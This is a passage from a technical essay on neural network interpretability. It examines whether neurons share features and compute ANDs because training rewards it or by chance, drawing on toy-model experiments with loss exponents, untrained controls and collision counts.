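An AND that is readable in a network may not be used, and one that is used may not have been improved by training. A random layer makes ANDs readable even when nothing uses them. In Newgas's network with frozen neurons, the readout uses ANDs that training never improved. When both layers were trained, the ANDs became readable, used and somewhat improved, but their use was built into the task, because the loss scored every AND directly. In a larger network, training could also improve an AND that no later layer reads, as a side effect of changing the same weights for another reason.

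In a simulation for *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) found that readout accuracy can be a poor guide to how much training has changed a network. They drew points from a square, passed the two coordinates through 256 fixed random cosine functions and then a small ReLU network, and fitted readouts for the coordinates. At a width of about 100, readouts from an untrained network were already as good as those from a trained one.

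Kutluozen and colleagues then reversed the test and measured how much of the variation in the network's output features was a linear function of the two coordinates. At a width of 1,024, the share was about 20 percent in the untrained network, 78 percent after training without weight decay, and 99 percent after training with strong weight decay. Both trained networks had perfect readouts. Training had greatly reorganised the features, which comparing readouts alone would not have revealed. The experiment tested coordinates, not ANDs, but there is no obvious reason why relying on readouts alone would be less misleading for ANDs. This is also another case in which weight decay shaped the representation without improving the readouts.

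### Free mixing as an exaptation

The frozen first layer is a very clear example of exaptation. Its weights mix the inputs because they were drawn at random, and training never changed them. The mixing therefore cannot be an adaptation for computing ANDs, but the trained readout still uses it.

Something similar might happen in language models. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, Marks (2024) allows that readable XORs ("one or the other but not both") may be there "by accident" or as a side effect of some other useful computation, and compares them with ANDs, which a model represents automatically. A comment on the post mentions reservoir computing, in which engineers train only the readout of a fixed random network. On this view, early layers produce many random combinations, and later layers pick out the ones that suit the prompt.

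The case is less clear when all the layers train. Once readouts depend on mixed neurons, a change that separates the features again will often raise the loss, so a computing benefit could preserve the mixing. Under Wright's definition, computing would then be a function of the mixing, even though the mixing began at random. Researchers could test this by ending the reward for the ANDs partway through training and seeing whether the mixing disappears.

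If training changed the random weights to two-valued ones because this lowered the error on the ANDs, the change would be a secondary adaptation in Gould and Vrba's sense.

### What an untrained control can rule out

Anyone who finds ANDs in a trained layer can fit the same readouts to an untrained copy of the network. If these do equally well, finding the ANDs is not evidence that training put them there. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) makes this kind of comparison for a network that designs molecules. Across 32,054 molecules, readouts from an untrained copy recovered every property nearly as well as readouts from the trained network, with scores differing by at most 0.036. For drug-likeness, the main property of interest, the scores were 0.581 and 0.586.

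Untrained networks do not always match trained ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for 175 features in three language models and in copies with random weights. None of the features scored high enough to count as discoveries in the random copies of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, but 11 did in the random copy of Mistral 7B.

The two results are compatible, because random layers can only mix what they receive. A molecule's size and weight follow almost directly from the network's input, a list of atoms, while the meaning of a text is much less directly related to its word vectors. The theorem of Hänni and colleagues likewise takes the features as given. A random layer can make "in French and about law" readable only if "in French" and "about law" already reach it in a suitable form. An entirely untrained network may therefore lack the AND only because it lacks the features to combine.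 A better test of a single layer keeps the trained layers before it, randomises only that layer's weights, and fits new readouts, which is close to what Newgas did.

For a fair comparison, the two networks also need the same width and the same amount of data for fitting, and their readouts must be tested on inputs that weren't used for fitting. A readout with 1,000 weights can usually reproduce any answers on 1,000 inputs, so testing it on those same inputs can make a random layer look far better than it is.

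An untrained layer can do as well as the trained one even if the trained network uses the ANDs and training changed its neurons. If the untrained layer does much worse, training has clearly improved the computation. In the fourth-power-loss study, for example, Shi and colleagues report that a random network had 56 times the loss of the trained one. However, a layer with dense random weights shares its neurons from the start. The comparison can therefore show that training made shared neurons better at computing, but not whether they would have stopped sharing without that benefit. Testing that requires changing the reward or the width of the layer.

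## Small trained networks that are rewarded for shared computation

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compute the absolute value of each input feature, rather than just store the features. Because |x| equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), a network with dedicated neurons needs two for each feature. The researchers wanted to see whether features would share neurons when the network had fewer than two neurons per feature.

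### The absolute-value network

The features and the loss are the same as in the storage experiment, except that an active feature takes a random value between −1 and 1. A layer of ReLU neurons receives the features, and a second set of weights combines the neurons into one output per feature. Each output has its own bias and ReLU.

With three features and six neurons, the trained network gave each feature its own two neurons and computed the absolute values exactly. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with 100 features and only 40 neurons, making each feature 80 percent as important as the one before. When features were often active, each neuron served a single feature. When they were rare enough, features shared neurons, and the network represented more features than it had neurons. Without sharing, 40 neurons can handle the 20 most important features exactly, at two neurons per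 feature. The other 80 features account for only about 1.2 percent of the total importance, so training led to sharing even though the benefit was quite small.

At intermediate levels of sparsity, the most important features tended to keep dedicated neurons, while some other neurons each served many features. Many neurons had a large weight for one main feature and smaller weights for one or more others. Elhage and colleagues could not measure the benefit of sharing by comparing losses at different levels of sparsity, because changing the sparsity also changes the task.

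One of the networks limited interference by using one neuron to cancel a large error caused by another. Suppose neuron A has weights of 2 on x₁ and −½ on x₂, and passes its output to y₁ with a weight of ½ and to y₂ with a weight of 2. If x₁ is 0 and x₂ is −1, A outputs ½. This adds 1 to y₂, which is correct, and ¼ to y₁, which should be 0. If x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, A outputs 2. This adds 1 to y₁, which is correct, but 4 to y₂, which should be 0. A second neuron prevents this larger error by strongly inhibiting y₂ whenever x₁ is positive. The total for y₂ then falls below zero, and the ReLU on the output turns it into 0.

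The remaining interference is ¼. If A had weights of 1 and −1 and sent equal output to both features, each feature would cause interference of 1 in the other's output. The inhibition does not have to be precise, because the output ReLU turns any negative total into 0.

### Fifty neurons and a hundred ReLUs

The next attempt, the compressed-computation network of Braun and colleagues, led to a dispute. The network had 50 neurons to compute 100 ReLUs, and a residual connection, which adds the input directly to the neurons' output. The target for each feature was therefore x + ReLU(x), with the residual connection meant to supply the x.

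Bhagat and colleagues derive the loss of a network that computes 50 of the ReLUs perfectly and ignores the rest. An active feature is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1, so ignoring it gives an average squared error of ½ × ⅓, or about 0.1667. Half of the features add no error, so the average loss is 0.0833 per feature. The trained network reached about 0.06, which seemed possible only if the neurons were computing more than 50 ReLUs.

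Bhagat and colleagues found another explanation in the residual connection. Each feature enters the network's 1,000-dimensional space along a random direction, and any two of these directions overlap slightly, typically by about 0.03. Reading x₁ back from the residual connection therefore returns x₁ plus a small multiple of every other active feature. The neurons can lower the loss by cancelling these extra terms. Algebraically, the neurons are learning the target

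y = ReLU(x) + Mx,

where the matrix M contains the unwanted overlaps. Braun and colleagues had added a second task, linear mixing, without intending to.

When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the network's loss on sparse inputs no longer fell below 0.0833. When they varied the size of the random entries in M from 0 to 0.08, the loss fell until the entries were about 0.03, close to their size in the original network, and then rose again. They also took a network trained with mixing and continued its training without mixing, and its loss went straight back to the naive level. If the mixing had merely helped training find a good way to compute the ReLUs, the network should have kept its advantage.

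The advantage probably arises because mixing makes some combinations of features matter more than others, so 50 neurons can concentrate on the 50 most valuable combinations, as the trained neurons mostly did. Without mixing, all 100 features matter equally, and 50 neurons can capture only about half of what the network has to produce. Bhagat and colleagues also calculated weights from M alone, which beat the naive loss over a range of mixing sizes but did not match the trained network. Shi and colleagues point out that the curves come from single runs without error bars, and that the full mechanism is still unknown.

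The neurons in this network were shared, with several contributing to each feature. Sharing also lowered the loss, but this advantage disappeared when the mixing did. The adaptive account could therefore be true of this network, but with a different benefit from the one the researchers first proposed. Changing one part of the reward exposed this mistake, which was not visible from the shared weights or the low loss.

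### Changing the exponent of the loss

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed the residual connection, so the neurons had to compute only the ReLUs. They credit the idea of changing the loss to a comment by Lucius Bushnaq, who had worked on the original network. Heimersheim is an author of all three papers in the dispute.

Their loss is the average of |error|^q, where q = 2 gives the usual squared error. Each of the 100 features is active with probability 0.02, so an input has two active features on average. The 50 neurons have no biases, and the outputs are weighted sums without a ReLU.

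Every network trained with squared error computed half the features almost perfectly and ignored the others. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measure this pattern with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the features' errors divided by their mean. It equals 1 when half the features have no error and the other half all have the same large error, and they measured 0.999. With loss exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8, the coefficient fell to between 0.028 and 0.046, so the error was nearly the same for all 100 features. The coefficient varied by at most 0.003 across random seeds.

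Restoring the 1,000-dimensional space without the residual connection did not change the result. With a space of only 50 dimensions, which forces the inputs themselves into superposition, the coefficient was 0.20 under the fourth-power loss. A larger network with 1,000 features and 500 neurons had a coefficient of 0.06. For these two variants, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim checked only how evenly the errors were spread, not how the networks computed.

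*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) reports the same contrast across 400 small networks of several widths. It compares the interference in each network's code, under the best linear readout, with the minimum possible for any code of the same size. The interference was between about 19 and 32 times this minimum under squared error, and 1.0002 times under the fourth-power loss. Under squared error, at least one feature could not be read reliably even when it was the only one active. Under the fourth-power loss, every feature could be read reliably with up to four features active in the narrowest networks, and up to ten in the widest.

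Random codes also reach a ratio close to 1, so such a ratio is less impressive than it seems. Trained codes tolerated more active features than untrained ones, but this advantage shrank from a factor of 1.42 to 1.18 as the networks became wider.

### The learned code

Under the fourth-power loss, each feature strongly activates a small group of neurons, which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call its codeword. Each codeword contains five to seven of the 50 neurons, and each neuron belongs to the codewords of 10 to 12 features. The weights from a feature to the neurons in its codeword average 0.34, and those to the other neurons average −0.02. When a feature is the only active one and its value is positive, the neurons in its codeword fire and the others stay at zero.

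Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested whether the codeword identifies the feature by taking the activations that one feature produces and placing them on the codeword neurons of another. In every pair of features with codewords of equal length, the second feature then had the largest output. The set of active neurons therefore identifies the feature, and the exact strengths of their activations matter little.

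The readout is almost proportional to the pseudoinverse of the input weights, which is the closest thing to an inverse for a matrix that maps 100 features to 50 neurons. Once the codewords are known, three numbers describe most of the network: the weight inside a codeword, the weight outside it and the scale of the readout. A network rebuilt from the codewords and these three numbers has 1.13 times the loss of the trained one.

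The trained network has a much lower loss than the other networks. A network that handles half the features perfectly and ignores the rest has 28 times the trained network's loss, or 26 times if a constant offset is added to the ignored outputs. The random network mentioned earlier has 56 times the trained network's loss.

The choice of which features share a neuron matters much less. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim drew codewords of five neurons at random, then rearranged them so that no pair overlapped too much and every neuron served the same number of features. The loss was 1.12 times that of the trained network, compared with 1.90 times for random codewords without this rearrangement. So a benefit can explain why features share neurons, even if chance determines which features share the same ones.

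Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call the network "an empirical instance" of the sparse random codes that Hänni and colleagues proposed, but they describe the match as suggestive. The network computes ReLUs of continuous values instead of ANDs and has no layer for correcting errors. Its output for an active feature is also only about 81 percent of the correct value.

### Why a higher power favours sharing

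A calculation with two features and one neuron shows why the exponent matters. Suppose exactly one feature is active at a time, with a value of 1. A neuron dedicated to the first feature computes ReLU(x₁) perfectly and leaves the second output at 0. Over the two possible inputs, the four errors are 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the total loss is 1 for any exponent.

A shared neuron computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂), which is 1 on both inputs. It can't tell which feature is active, so the best it can do is to send ½ to each output. All four errors are then ½, and the loss is

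4 × (½)^q = 2^(2 − q).

This is 1 when q = 2, so sharing and dedicating the neuron are equally good under squared error. At q = 4, the shared neuron has a quarter of the dedicated neuron's loss. If q is below 2, the dedicated neuron is better. Sharing replaces one large error with several smaller ones, so a higher exponent favors sharing.

With 100 features and 50 neurons, the interference can spread over many more outputs. Borobia and colleagues prove that if every feature is read back at full strength, the squared interference in each of the other outputs must average at least 50/(50 × 99), or about 0.01. In the ideal case, each of the 99 other outputs is therefore off by about 0.1. If the network multiplies all its outputs by a number g, the loss for one active feature with a value of 1 is

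(1 − g)^q + 99 × (0.1g)^q.

The dedicated network has an average loss of ½, because it gets half the features right and has an error of 1 on the others. The table gives the loss with sharing as a multiple of the loss with dedicated neurons, using the best g for each exponent.

| Exponent q | Two features, one neuron | 100 features, 50 neurons, ideal code |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
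| 3 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.011 |

At q = 4, the best g is 0.82, close to the 81 percent that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured. They likewise explain the shortfall as a way to limit interference. The ideal code's loss would be 1/89 of the dedicated network's, while the trained network's loss is 1/28 of it. Some gap is expected because real interference is not perfectly even and several features are often active together.

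The tie at q = 2 is harder to interpret. With one feature active at a time, no arrangement of 50 neurons with linear outputs can have a lower squared error than dedicated neurons, for the same reason as in the earlier example with 4,950 ANDs, but some shared arrangements do equally well. In the two-feature case, inputs on which both features are active change the comparison by less than 1 percent at an activation probability of 0.02. The calculation therefore explains why sharing neurons has almost no advantage under squared error, but not why training settled on dedicated neurons in every run. When the losses are this close, the path that training takes may determine which arrangement it reaches.

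### Why squared error allowed sharing before

The absolute-value network was also trained with squared error, yet its features shared neurons. The most likely reason is the ReLU on each output, which can remove interference between features. In the same 50-neuron code with outputs at full strength, an active feature with a value between 0 and 1 adds at most about 0.1 to each of the other outputs. A bias of −0.1 followed by a ReLU removes this interference. The active feature's own output is then too low by at most 0.1, which is a squared error of at most 0.01. Dedicated neurons have an average squared error of 0.167 on the same inputs, so sharing gives a much lower loss even though the exponent is still 2.

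The output ReLU also explains why squared error leads features to share dimensions in the storage models of Elhage and colleagues but not in the 50-neuron network. In the storage models too, sharing was worthwhile only with a ReLU on the outputs. Shi and colleagues, who point out this contrast, warn against inferring a general difference between storage and computation from it.

The two experiments differ in other ways, such as the function they compute and the importance of the features, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. One could test it by giving the 50-neuron network an output ReLU and a bias, and training it with squared error. If the explanation is right, the features should begin to share neurons.

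The absolute-value network has 40 ReLU neurons in the middle and another 100 ReLUs on its outputs. It therefore has more nonlinearities than the 100 functions it computes and does not strictly meet the definition that Bhagat and colleagues use, although computing 100 absolute values exactly would take 200 dedicated neurons. The output ReLUs can be left out of the count only if a later layer needs a separate neuron for each function anyway. Otherwise, as with the ANDs, removing the interference may take as many neurons as sharing saved.

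The reweighted squared error in *Compressed Computation* favours sharing in a similar way, because it gives less weight to the many errors on ANDs that are false. These losses and networks differ in form, but they all reduce the penalty for small interference relative to the penalty for not computing a function at all.

### Learned ANDs and sets of tokens

Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained two-layer networks on functions closer to logical decisions: formulas made of sparse pairwise ANDs. According to Shi and colleagues, the signs of the learned weights formed patterns that route inputs through channels for particular outputs. Adler and Shavit's hand-built networks also use channels, so training can find structures related to those in the theory. The signs of the weights do not show how much the structure lowers the loss, or whether it would disappear if it no longer lowered the loss.

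Gibson (2026), in *Neural networks learn Bloom filters*, trained a network to identify which tokens (words or pieces of words) are present in a weighted sum of token vectors. Each sum contains only a few tokens, from a vocabulary much larger than the network's width. The network must give all the tokens in the sum the same probability, whatever their weights, and give every other token a probability of zero. It has one layer of ReLU neurons and a residual connection, followed by a softmax, which exponentiates each token's score and rescales the results into probabilities that add up to 1.

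Training gave each token its own seemingly random pattern of connections to the neurons. Gibson compares the network to a Bloom filter, a compact way to record a set. The filter switches on several bits for each member, and accepts an item if all of that item's bits are on. It never misses a member, but occasionally accepts an outsider whose bits were all switched on by members.

In the trained network, some positions in the combined pattern start out much stronger than others because several chosen tokens may contribute to the same one. The neurons reduce these differences until every position in use has roughly the same value, so each token's score depends on how much of its pattern is present. When the combined pattern happened to include all of an unchosen token's pattern, the network gave that token about the same probability as the chosen ones, but a smaller probability if one position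 was missing. These errors are good evidence for the proposed mechanism, although Gibson cannot fully explain why the chosen tokens end up with such similar probabilities.

The 50-neuron network trained with the fourth-power loss and Gibson's network both learned binary codes, even though the first has to preserve the size of each positive value and the second has to discard it. Such codes are therefore less likely to be peculiar to one task or one exponent.

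### What the dependence on the loss means for adaptation

Changing the exponent of the loss comes close to a direct test of the adaptive account, because it changes only the reward and keeps the inputs, the functions and the number of neurons the same. Features share neurons when sharing lowers the loss, but not when it offers no real advantage. The runs under squared error also start from random weights that connect every feature to every neuron, but they end with dedicated neurons, so random starting weights alone are not enough to keep neurons shared in this set-up.

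The experiment also does well on the other tests. The benefit is large, every training run reaches it from ordinary starting weights, and the readout uses the shared code. Together, the results are strong evidence that this small network's features share neurons because sharing lowers the loss.

A remaining objection is that the exponent affects how training proceeds as well as which network is best. Under a fourth-power loss, large errors dominate the weight updates, and small ones barely change the weights. To separate these effects, one could train a network under the fourth-power loss until its features share neurons, then switch to squared error. If the features kept sharing neurons, the sharing would have persisted after its benefit was gone. If each neuron went back to representing a single feature, something in training under squared error would have to be undoing the sharing, since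 the squared error is almost the same with or without it.

Because the benefit of sharing neurons depends on the loss, a network with more functions than neurons does not necessarily gain by sharing. The 50-neuron network has 100 functions to compute under every exponent, but at q = 2 it gains almost nothing by sharing. To argue that a real layer shares neurons in order to compute, one has to show both that it has more functions than neurons and that many small errors increase the loss less than leaving some functions out.

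It is also unclear whether the benefit comes from computing or from storage. Everything the outputs receive passes through 50 neurons, so the layer must carry 100 features in 50 dimensions as well as apply the ReLUs. Storage alone might therefore explain why features share neurons. The same problem affects the absolute-value network, which has 100 features and 40 neurons, and Gibson's network, whose vocabulary is much larger than its width.

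The earlier layer with 100 inputs and 200 neurons would allow a better test, because it can store its inputs without sharing neurons. It could learn 1,000 chosen ANDs, once under squared error and once under the fourth-power loss. If it shared neurons only under the fourth-power loss, the benefit of sharing would have to come from computation. The universal AND networks in *Compressed Computation* also have enough neurons for their inputs, but they kept sharing neurons even when they had enough to give each AND its own, so that benefit alone cannot explain their sharing.

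### Does cross-entropy favour sharing?

Language models usually learn to predict the next token by minimizing the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. Gibson's loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. When the target is fixed, the two losses differ only by a constant, so they train a network in the same way. Gibson's network is therefore the most relevant of these examples to language models, although it's far simpler.

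Cross-entropy can favour sharing, as in a network with 100 possible tokens and 50 neurons. Suppose each input has one correct token. Dedicated neurons can identify 50 of the tokens perfectly. For any other token, no neuron fires, and the best the network can do is assign equal probability to the remaining 50. The loss is then ln 50, or about 3.9, for each of those tokens, and averages almost 2 over all 100. With the ideal shared code described earlier, the correct token could have a score of 10 and every other token a score of 1. The softmax then gives the correct token a probability of almost 0.99, and the loss is about 0.012.

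Small errors in the scores also add less to the loss than they would under squared error. If every score in a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens were off by 0.1, up or down at random, the squared errors would add up to 500. The cross-entropy would rise by only about 0.005 on average, because each error contributes roughly in proportion to its token's probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. But if a network does not use a feature that should raise the correct token's probability from 0.001 to 0.5, its cross-entropy on that input is about 6.2 higher.

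In this respect, cross-entropy with a softmax is closer to the absolute-value network and the higher exponents than to squared error with linear outputs. The softmax suppresses small interference, somewhat as an output ReLU does, and a confident mistake produces a large loss. But this advantage applies to storage as well as computation. Even a network without ReLUs could use a softmax to distinguish many tokens using only a few dimensions.

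The comparison is also weaker for layers in the middle of a language model. Their interference reaches the scores only through later layers, which may remove it, as an output ReLU would, or amplify it. So the cross-entropy does not correspond to any single exponent for a middle layer, and neurons may be shared or dedicated for quite different reasons in two layers of the same model.

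## Small trained networks that share neurons without needing to

The best evidence for the incidental account comes from networks with enough neurons for every feature to have its own. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) show in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that neurons in such networks can still come to represent unrelated features, which they call incidental polysemanticity. The random starting weights happen to favour the same neuron for two features, and training then strengthens the overlap.

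### How two features end up on one neuron

*Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary report on the same work, describes a network much like the storage model of Elhage and colleagues. It passes n features through m neurons, where m is at least n, and returns ReLU(WWᵀx). Only the outputs have a ReLU, so a neuron's activation can be negative. Every training input contains exactly one active feature, with a value of 1. The loss also includes L1 regularisation, a penalty on the absolute size of the activations. When feature i is active alone, the activations are simply its direction wᵢ, so the total loss is

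Σᵢ [(1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·wⱼ)² + λ‖wᵢ‖₁],

where ‖wᵢ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the feature's weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Each feature starts with a small random weight on every neuron. If we ignore interference, which is weak at first, the size w of a weight changes at the rate 4(1 − |wᵢ|²)w − λ. The first term is proportional to the weight, but the penalty λ is the same for every weight, so large weights grow and small ones shrink. Once the length of the feature's weight vector wᵢ has settled, the threshold between them is |wᵢ|²/‖wᵢ‖₁. With 256 neurons, this is about 0.08 while the weights are still spread out, and only about a fifth of them exceed it. The threshold rises as the small weights disappear, until only one weight remains, usually the one that was largest at the start.

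Two features collide if both have their largest weight on the same neuron. Wherever the largest weight of feature i is, feature j has a 1 in m chance of having its own largest weight there too. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of collisions is

n(n − 1)/(2m).

In half of the collisions, the two weights have the same sign. Each feature then activates the other's output, and training shrinks both weights until the neuron stops representing at least one of the features. In the other half, the signs are opposite, so the output ReLU removes the interference and the loss doesn't penalize sharing. The expected number of shared neurons is therefore n(n − 1)/(4m), or about n²/(4m).

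The 256 features form 32,640 pairs, which gives 127.5 expected collisions and about 64 shared neurons in a layer of 256 neurons. Those 64 neurons hold half of the features. If every feature ends up on some neuron, another 64 neurons hold no features.

| Neurons | Expected collisions | Expected shared neurons | Features that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 127.5 | 64 | 50% |
| 1,024 | 32 | 16 | 12% |
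| 4,096 | 8 | 4 | 3% |
| 16,384 | 2 | 1 | 0.8% |

The researchers trained networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The number of shared neurons followed the predicted trend, and the constant of 1/4 was fairly accurate. Its accuracy is a little surprising at 256 neurons, where three or more features often compete for one neuron. This may be because each neuron has two places, one for each sign. If the features end up in random places, with at most one in each, the expected number of neurons with both places filled is n(n − 1)/(2(2m − 1)), which is again about 64 at 256 neurons.

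On these inputs, an opposite pair has exactly the same loss as two dedicated neurons, even with the penalty included. Training puts each feature on the neuron because that lowers the loss, but putting both on the same neuron lowers it no more than using separate neurons would. By Wright's definition, representing each feature is therefore a function of the neuron, but sharing has no function.

The penalty concentrates each feature on one neuron. Without it, rotating all the directions together would leave the loss unchanged, so neurons would generally have some weight on every feature. The report acknowledges that L1 penalties on activations are not very common in practice, and suggests looking for the same winner-take-all process with other causes, such as nonlinear neurons. A ReLU neuron could not separate two features by sign, but later layers might use context to tell them apart if the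 two never occur in the same context.

### Noise and features that occur together

Lecomte and colleagues name noise in the neurons as another cause of incidental sharing. But in a network like this one, noise could also make sharing useful. Suppose each neuron has small random noise with variance σ², and only x₁ is active. If x₂ has its own neuron, its output is the ReLU of pure noise, with an average squared error of σ²/2. If x₂ instead shares x₁'s neuron with the opposite sign, its output stays at 0 unless the noise is larger than the signal, so sharing lowers the loss slightly. If that is why the pair stays together, the sharing is an adaptation to noise, even though it helps with neither storage nor computation.

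A commenter on *Incidental polysemanticity* objected that the result probably depends on never showing the network two features at once, and predicted that sharing would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features occurred together often enough. The reply was that most unrelated features rarely occur together, though the effect would be worth measuring.

The penalty might preserve some sharing even then. When both features of an opposite pair are active, they cancel, so dedicated neurons would have a lower loss. To separate the pair, training has to turn one feature's direction towards an unused neuron. Turning it by a small angle φ reduces the error in proportion to φ² but increases the penalty in proportion to φ, so the first small steps always raise the loss. If each feature is active on 1 percent of inputs and λ is 0.01, the direction has to turn by about 23 degrees before the loss falls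 below its starting value. Gradient descent with small steps would not get that far, so the pair would stay together even though sharing made the network worse, which is hard to explain as an adaptation. The calculation applies only to pairs that have already settled, so the commenter could still be right that fewer pairs would form.

### Equal loss with different amounts of sharing

Two years earlier, *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, 2022) had found that networks with the same loss can differ greatly in how much they share neurons. A fixed random map compressed 512 features into 64 dimensions, and a network with 1,024 ReLU neurons had to recover the value of each feature. About eight features were active at a time. The researchers presented each feature alone and counted a neuron as dedicated if one feature accounted for more than 99.9 percent of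 its summed responses.

When the biases started near zero, the amount of sharing depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps. At low rates, many neurons responded to a large fraction of the features. At the highest rate, 503 features had one dedicated neuron each, five had two, and the remaining four had nearly dedicated neurons. Jermyn and colleagues describe the losses as indistinguishable but also mention a slightly lower loss at higher learning rates, so sharing had no advantage either way.

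Starting the biases near −1 produced mostly dedicated neurons at every learning rate. At first no neuron fires, so the error cannot guide training. Weight decay then slowly moves the biases towards zero until neurons begin to respond. The dedicated neurons keep a moderately negative bias, which makes them ignore weak signals that are probably interference. Jermyn and colleagues turned the decay off for the second half of training, so that training then minimised the error alone. An L1 penalty on the activations also led to more dedicated neurons. This fits the collision model, in which the penalty removes most of the mixing and leaves only chance pairs.

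Even the networks with mostly dedicated neurons still had 65 shared ones, one more than their 64 input dimensions. This sharing was useful because together the neurons computed a nearly linear function that raised each feature's output by a small amount proportional to the feature's strength. The number of shared neurons grew with the number of input dimensions, from 33 with 32 dimensions to 130 with 128.

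Equal loss counts against the adaptive account because sharing neurons is a benefit only if it works better than the alternative. Here the alternative was a layer of mostly dedicated neurons, which training also reached with the same architecture, task and loss function. At low learning rates, training produced heavy sharing instead, but the final network was no better for it. The learning rate and starting biases affect only the path that training takes, so the path has to explain the difference. Jermyn and colleagues weakly believe that these networks lie in separate basins of the loss. If a path of equal loss connected the networks, the researchers would expect the amount of sharing to keep changing after the loss had levelled off.

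Their version of the absolute-value task is even less favourable to sharing, because the networks had 2,048 neurons for 512 features, twice as many as they needed to give each feature its own pair. The networks with more dedicated neurons had a lower loss, yet some training runs still ended with heavy sharing.

Equal loss at the end of training does not rule out an earlier advantage for sharing. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) compares a network that learned features one after another, in order of importance, with one that used superposition and learned them in parallel. The sequential network had learned only about the first 400 of 1,024 features, while the other was learning all of them and had a significantly lower loss in the middle of training. If Jermyn and colleagues' heavily shared networks had a similar early advantage, sharing might have been favoured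 at first and then persisted without a benefit. Comparing losses at earlier checkpoints would show whether they did.

### How far the result extends

None of these tasks rewards computing a function of several features. In the collision experiment, two features are never active together, so every pairwise AND is always 0 and the network has nothing to learn about ANDs. The absolute-value task requires a nonlinear operation, but each output depends on only one feature. A layer of 4,096 neurons is large enough to give each of 256 features its own neuron, but not each of their 32,640 pairwise ANDs. Sharing neurons could therefore help with computation even when it makes no difference to recovering the features. However, the universal AND networks still shared neurons when they had one for each AND, so sharing could be incidental even when training rewards joint computation.

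The colliding pairs would be of little use for computing an AND, because an opposite pair stores only x₁ − x₂, and the AND can't be recovered from that difference. An exaptation for computing ANDs would have to start from a different kind of mixing.

These results also concern shared neurons, which are not always a sign of superposition. Jermyn and colleagues use a measure that is applied to one neuron at a time, so it cannot distinguish overlapping directions from rotated ones. The pairs in the collision experiment do overlap, and a ReLU recovers both features, but the layer has a dimension for every feature. These neurons could therefore be shared by accident even if superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, is an adaptation.

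Width matters for the same reason. When Jermyn and colleagues varied the number of neurons, the more dedicated networks did slightly worse with 256, 384 and 512 neurons, and better once there were more neurons than features. With 128 or fewer, they saw no difference. They tentatively interpret sharing as a way to compensate for having too few neurons, which is close to the adaptive account.

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, studied narrow layers in the storage model with 10,000 features, about 50 of them active at a time. At every width they tried, the trained network represented more features than it had dimensions, as their approximation to the loss also predicts. Below a critical width, the network represented some features well and ignored the rest. Because all features were equally common and equally important, the loss can explain how many the network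 represents but not which ones. Chance in the starting weights or the training data must have determined which ones it kept.

Sparsity also doesn't reliably predict when features will share neurons. In the networks of Elhage and colleagues, features shared neurons when they were rare. In the recovery task of Jermyn and colleagues, dedicated neurons became scarcer as features became more frequent, and almost none remained when about 128 features were active at once. The 64 input dimensions could no longer separate so many active features, and the network switched to a rougher method of estimating them. If networks shared neurons to store more features, we would expect less sharing at high activity, but the increase here came from the compressed input, not a lack of neurons.

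### Following the causes into larger networks

Research on how features form during training has so far given only indirect evidence about these causes. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) offers a theory of why shared arrangements last. In toy models whose features use all the available capacity, gradient descent can settle into regular arrangements that are stable under further training. But an arrangement can be stable whether it arose because it was beneficial or by accident.

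*How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) follows a language model across checkpoints using sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break activations down into a few active directions at a time. Early in training, most directions responded to tokens with no clear meaning in common. At later checkpoints, directions increasingly matched single tokens and then concepts. One would expect this if a model starts with random mixtures and gradually organises them. But the study tracked directions rather than neurons, so it does not show whether features that shared a neuron early in training still shared it later.

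Shared neurons are difficult to measure in a language model. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) examined 407 words with at least two distinct meanings in nine models, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. Neuron activations overlapped more for the same word in different meanings than for different words with the same meaning. A neuron that fires for both a river bank and a savings bank may just detect the word "bank", which is one feature. In GPT-2, correcting for this reclassified between 6.5 and 10.4 percent of the neurons that had counted as polysemantic on a standard score, depending on the layers included, and neither account needs to explain those neurons.

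The small networks show that chance and the course of training can produce shared neurons that bring no benefit, and can preserve them even when sharing is a disadvantage. Nobody knows yet how many of a large model's shared neurons arose this way, partly because there is no full list of the features and functions that its layers carry. The collision formula predicts that doubling the width should halve the number of accidental pairs, which can be tested without such a list. If sharing came only from a lack of room, it should instead stop once there was enough room.

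*Incidental polysemanticity* also proposes a way to remove accidental sharing, which could be used to test individual neurons. The method is to duplicate a shared neuron, halve the outgoing weights of both copies so that the output stays the same, add a little noise to their incoming weights and continue training. If the copies specialise and the loss barely changes, the sharing was probably accidental. If the loss falls clearly, the layer had too few neurons. The test would need to be repeated, because two features that are each assigned to a copy at random will end up on the same one half of the time.

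## Trained language models: signs of shared computation

Researchers can train a small network many times with different rewards, but retraining a language model is expensive, so most evidence about shared computation in language models comes from examining models that are already trained. This evidence mostly concerns whether a conjunction is present in the activations or whether later layers use it. It seldom addresses whether sharing depends on a benefit. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a similar scale. They place successful probes (readouts fitted to labelled examples) near the bottom, and require an intervention with a measured change in behaviour for claims near the top.

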